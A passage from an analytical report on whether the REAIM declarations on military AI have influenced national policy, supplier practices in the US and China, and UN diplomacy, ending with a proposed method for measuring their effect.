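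Of the three, the Montreux Document is the most encouraging for REAIM, because it gained some force even though outsiders could not easily observe what it covered. That force came from large customers, which makes the companies that supply military AI especially important.

### Can the rules reach American and Chinese suppliers?

Companies can sell the same software to armies whose governments endorsed the declaration and to those whose governments did not. Designing one well-documented product is often cheaper than maintaining two versions. If a supplier tests its software properly for the Dutch army, an American or Indian buyer may therefore benefit too.

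UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is meant to give suppliers a common baseline. UNIDIR launched these voluntary guidelines in A Coruña but is still developing them with governments, companies and researchers. According to UNIDIR, industry representatives at the summit discussed how customers might misuse their products and where methods of assurance fall short. The framework cannot have had a measurable effect on weapons yet because it has no final text to comply with.

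The framework could influence American suppliers. Microsoft, which sells to the Pentagon, is contributing to it. A guideline that let suppliers forbid certain missions would conflict with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". Guidelines on testing for bias, recording where training data came from or warning users about known faults would not conflict with that demand, so they have a much better chance of affecting what American forces receive.

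Chinese suppliers will be harder to reach. UNIDIR names no Chinese company among its contributors, although some contributors have asked not to be named. Its staff met researchers from Tsinghua University's security centre during the summit, but the centre does not make weapons. State-owned manufacturers such as Norinco are unlikely to follow a UN guideline that Beijing dislikes.

Foreign customers might have more influence. China supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons, and Pakistan endorsed "Pathways to Action". If Pakistani procurement officials asked for test results and a record of known failures with every AI-enabled drone, Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to produce them. China's own forces would not have to use the results, but Chinese engineers would already have done some of the testing and documentation.

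Few buyers are likely to make such demands. Most countries at the 2025 consultations expected to buy military AI abroad, and many said they lacked the staff and money to assess it. In an exercise on buying AI systems, Afina found that third-party reviews received few votes in most regions, partly because participants worried about secrecy. Many participants also wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance after the sale, but most of them said their countries lacked the people to maintain advanced systems. Small buyers would probably need to share testers as well as standards.

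The Montreux precedent also benefited from US buying power, which UNIDIR's framework lacks. The US government was a very large customer for private security and chose to require membership of the industry association. The United States is also the largest customer for military AI, but it did not endorse REAIM's latest text or attend the UN's June talks on military AI. European and Asian endorsers would have to provide much of the commercial pressure themselves.

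### No effect found, or not yet measured?

The evidence so far supports different answers for different effects.

| Possible effect | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National policy | Some effect: Australia cites REAIM, and unnamed governments report its influence |
| Procurement and training | Not yet measured: endorsers have new rules, but no public comparison with earlier practice |
| Conduct in operations | Not yet measured |
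| Pressure on the United States and China | No effect found |
| UN diplomacy | Clear effect: REAIM's founders sponsored the resolutions on military AI |
| Binding law | None so far |

No effect was found for the United States and China, and this finding rests on observable evidence. The United States endorsed two texts but no later ones, while China's stated policy has barely changed since 2021. No public evidence connects their November agreement on human involvement to REAIM.

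The lack of evidence about conduct in operations does not show that the declarations have failed. "Pathways to Action" is only ten months old. A British digital programme that had started the day after the summit and applied every recommendation could deliver its software as late as February 2029 and still meet Britain's three-year limit. The earlier texts have had more time to affect conduct, but they were vaguer, so it is harder to say what would count as following them.

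Efforts to develop international law on military AI are also at an early stage. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues took this as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. Many governments may need to write a national policy on military AI before they can negotiate an international rule, and the best evidence of REAIM's influence is its effect on national policies.

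Defence ministries could provide better evidence without revealing secrets. Each could publish how many AI systems it had delayed, restricted or rejected after a test or legal review, with figures from before and after it endorsed a declaration. Researchers could then compare similar countries, such as Australia with New Zealand, which endorsed neither the 2023 nor the 2026 text, or Finland with Estonia, which had endorsed before but did not in 2026. If rejections and restrictions rose equally in both countries of a pair, REAIM would probably not be the cause.
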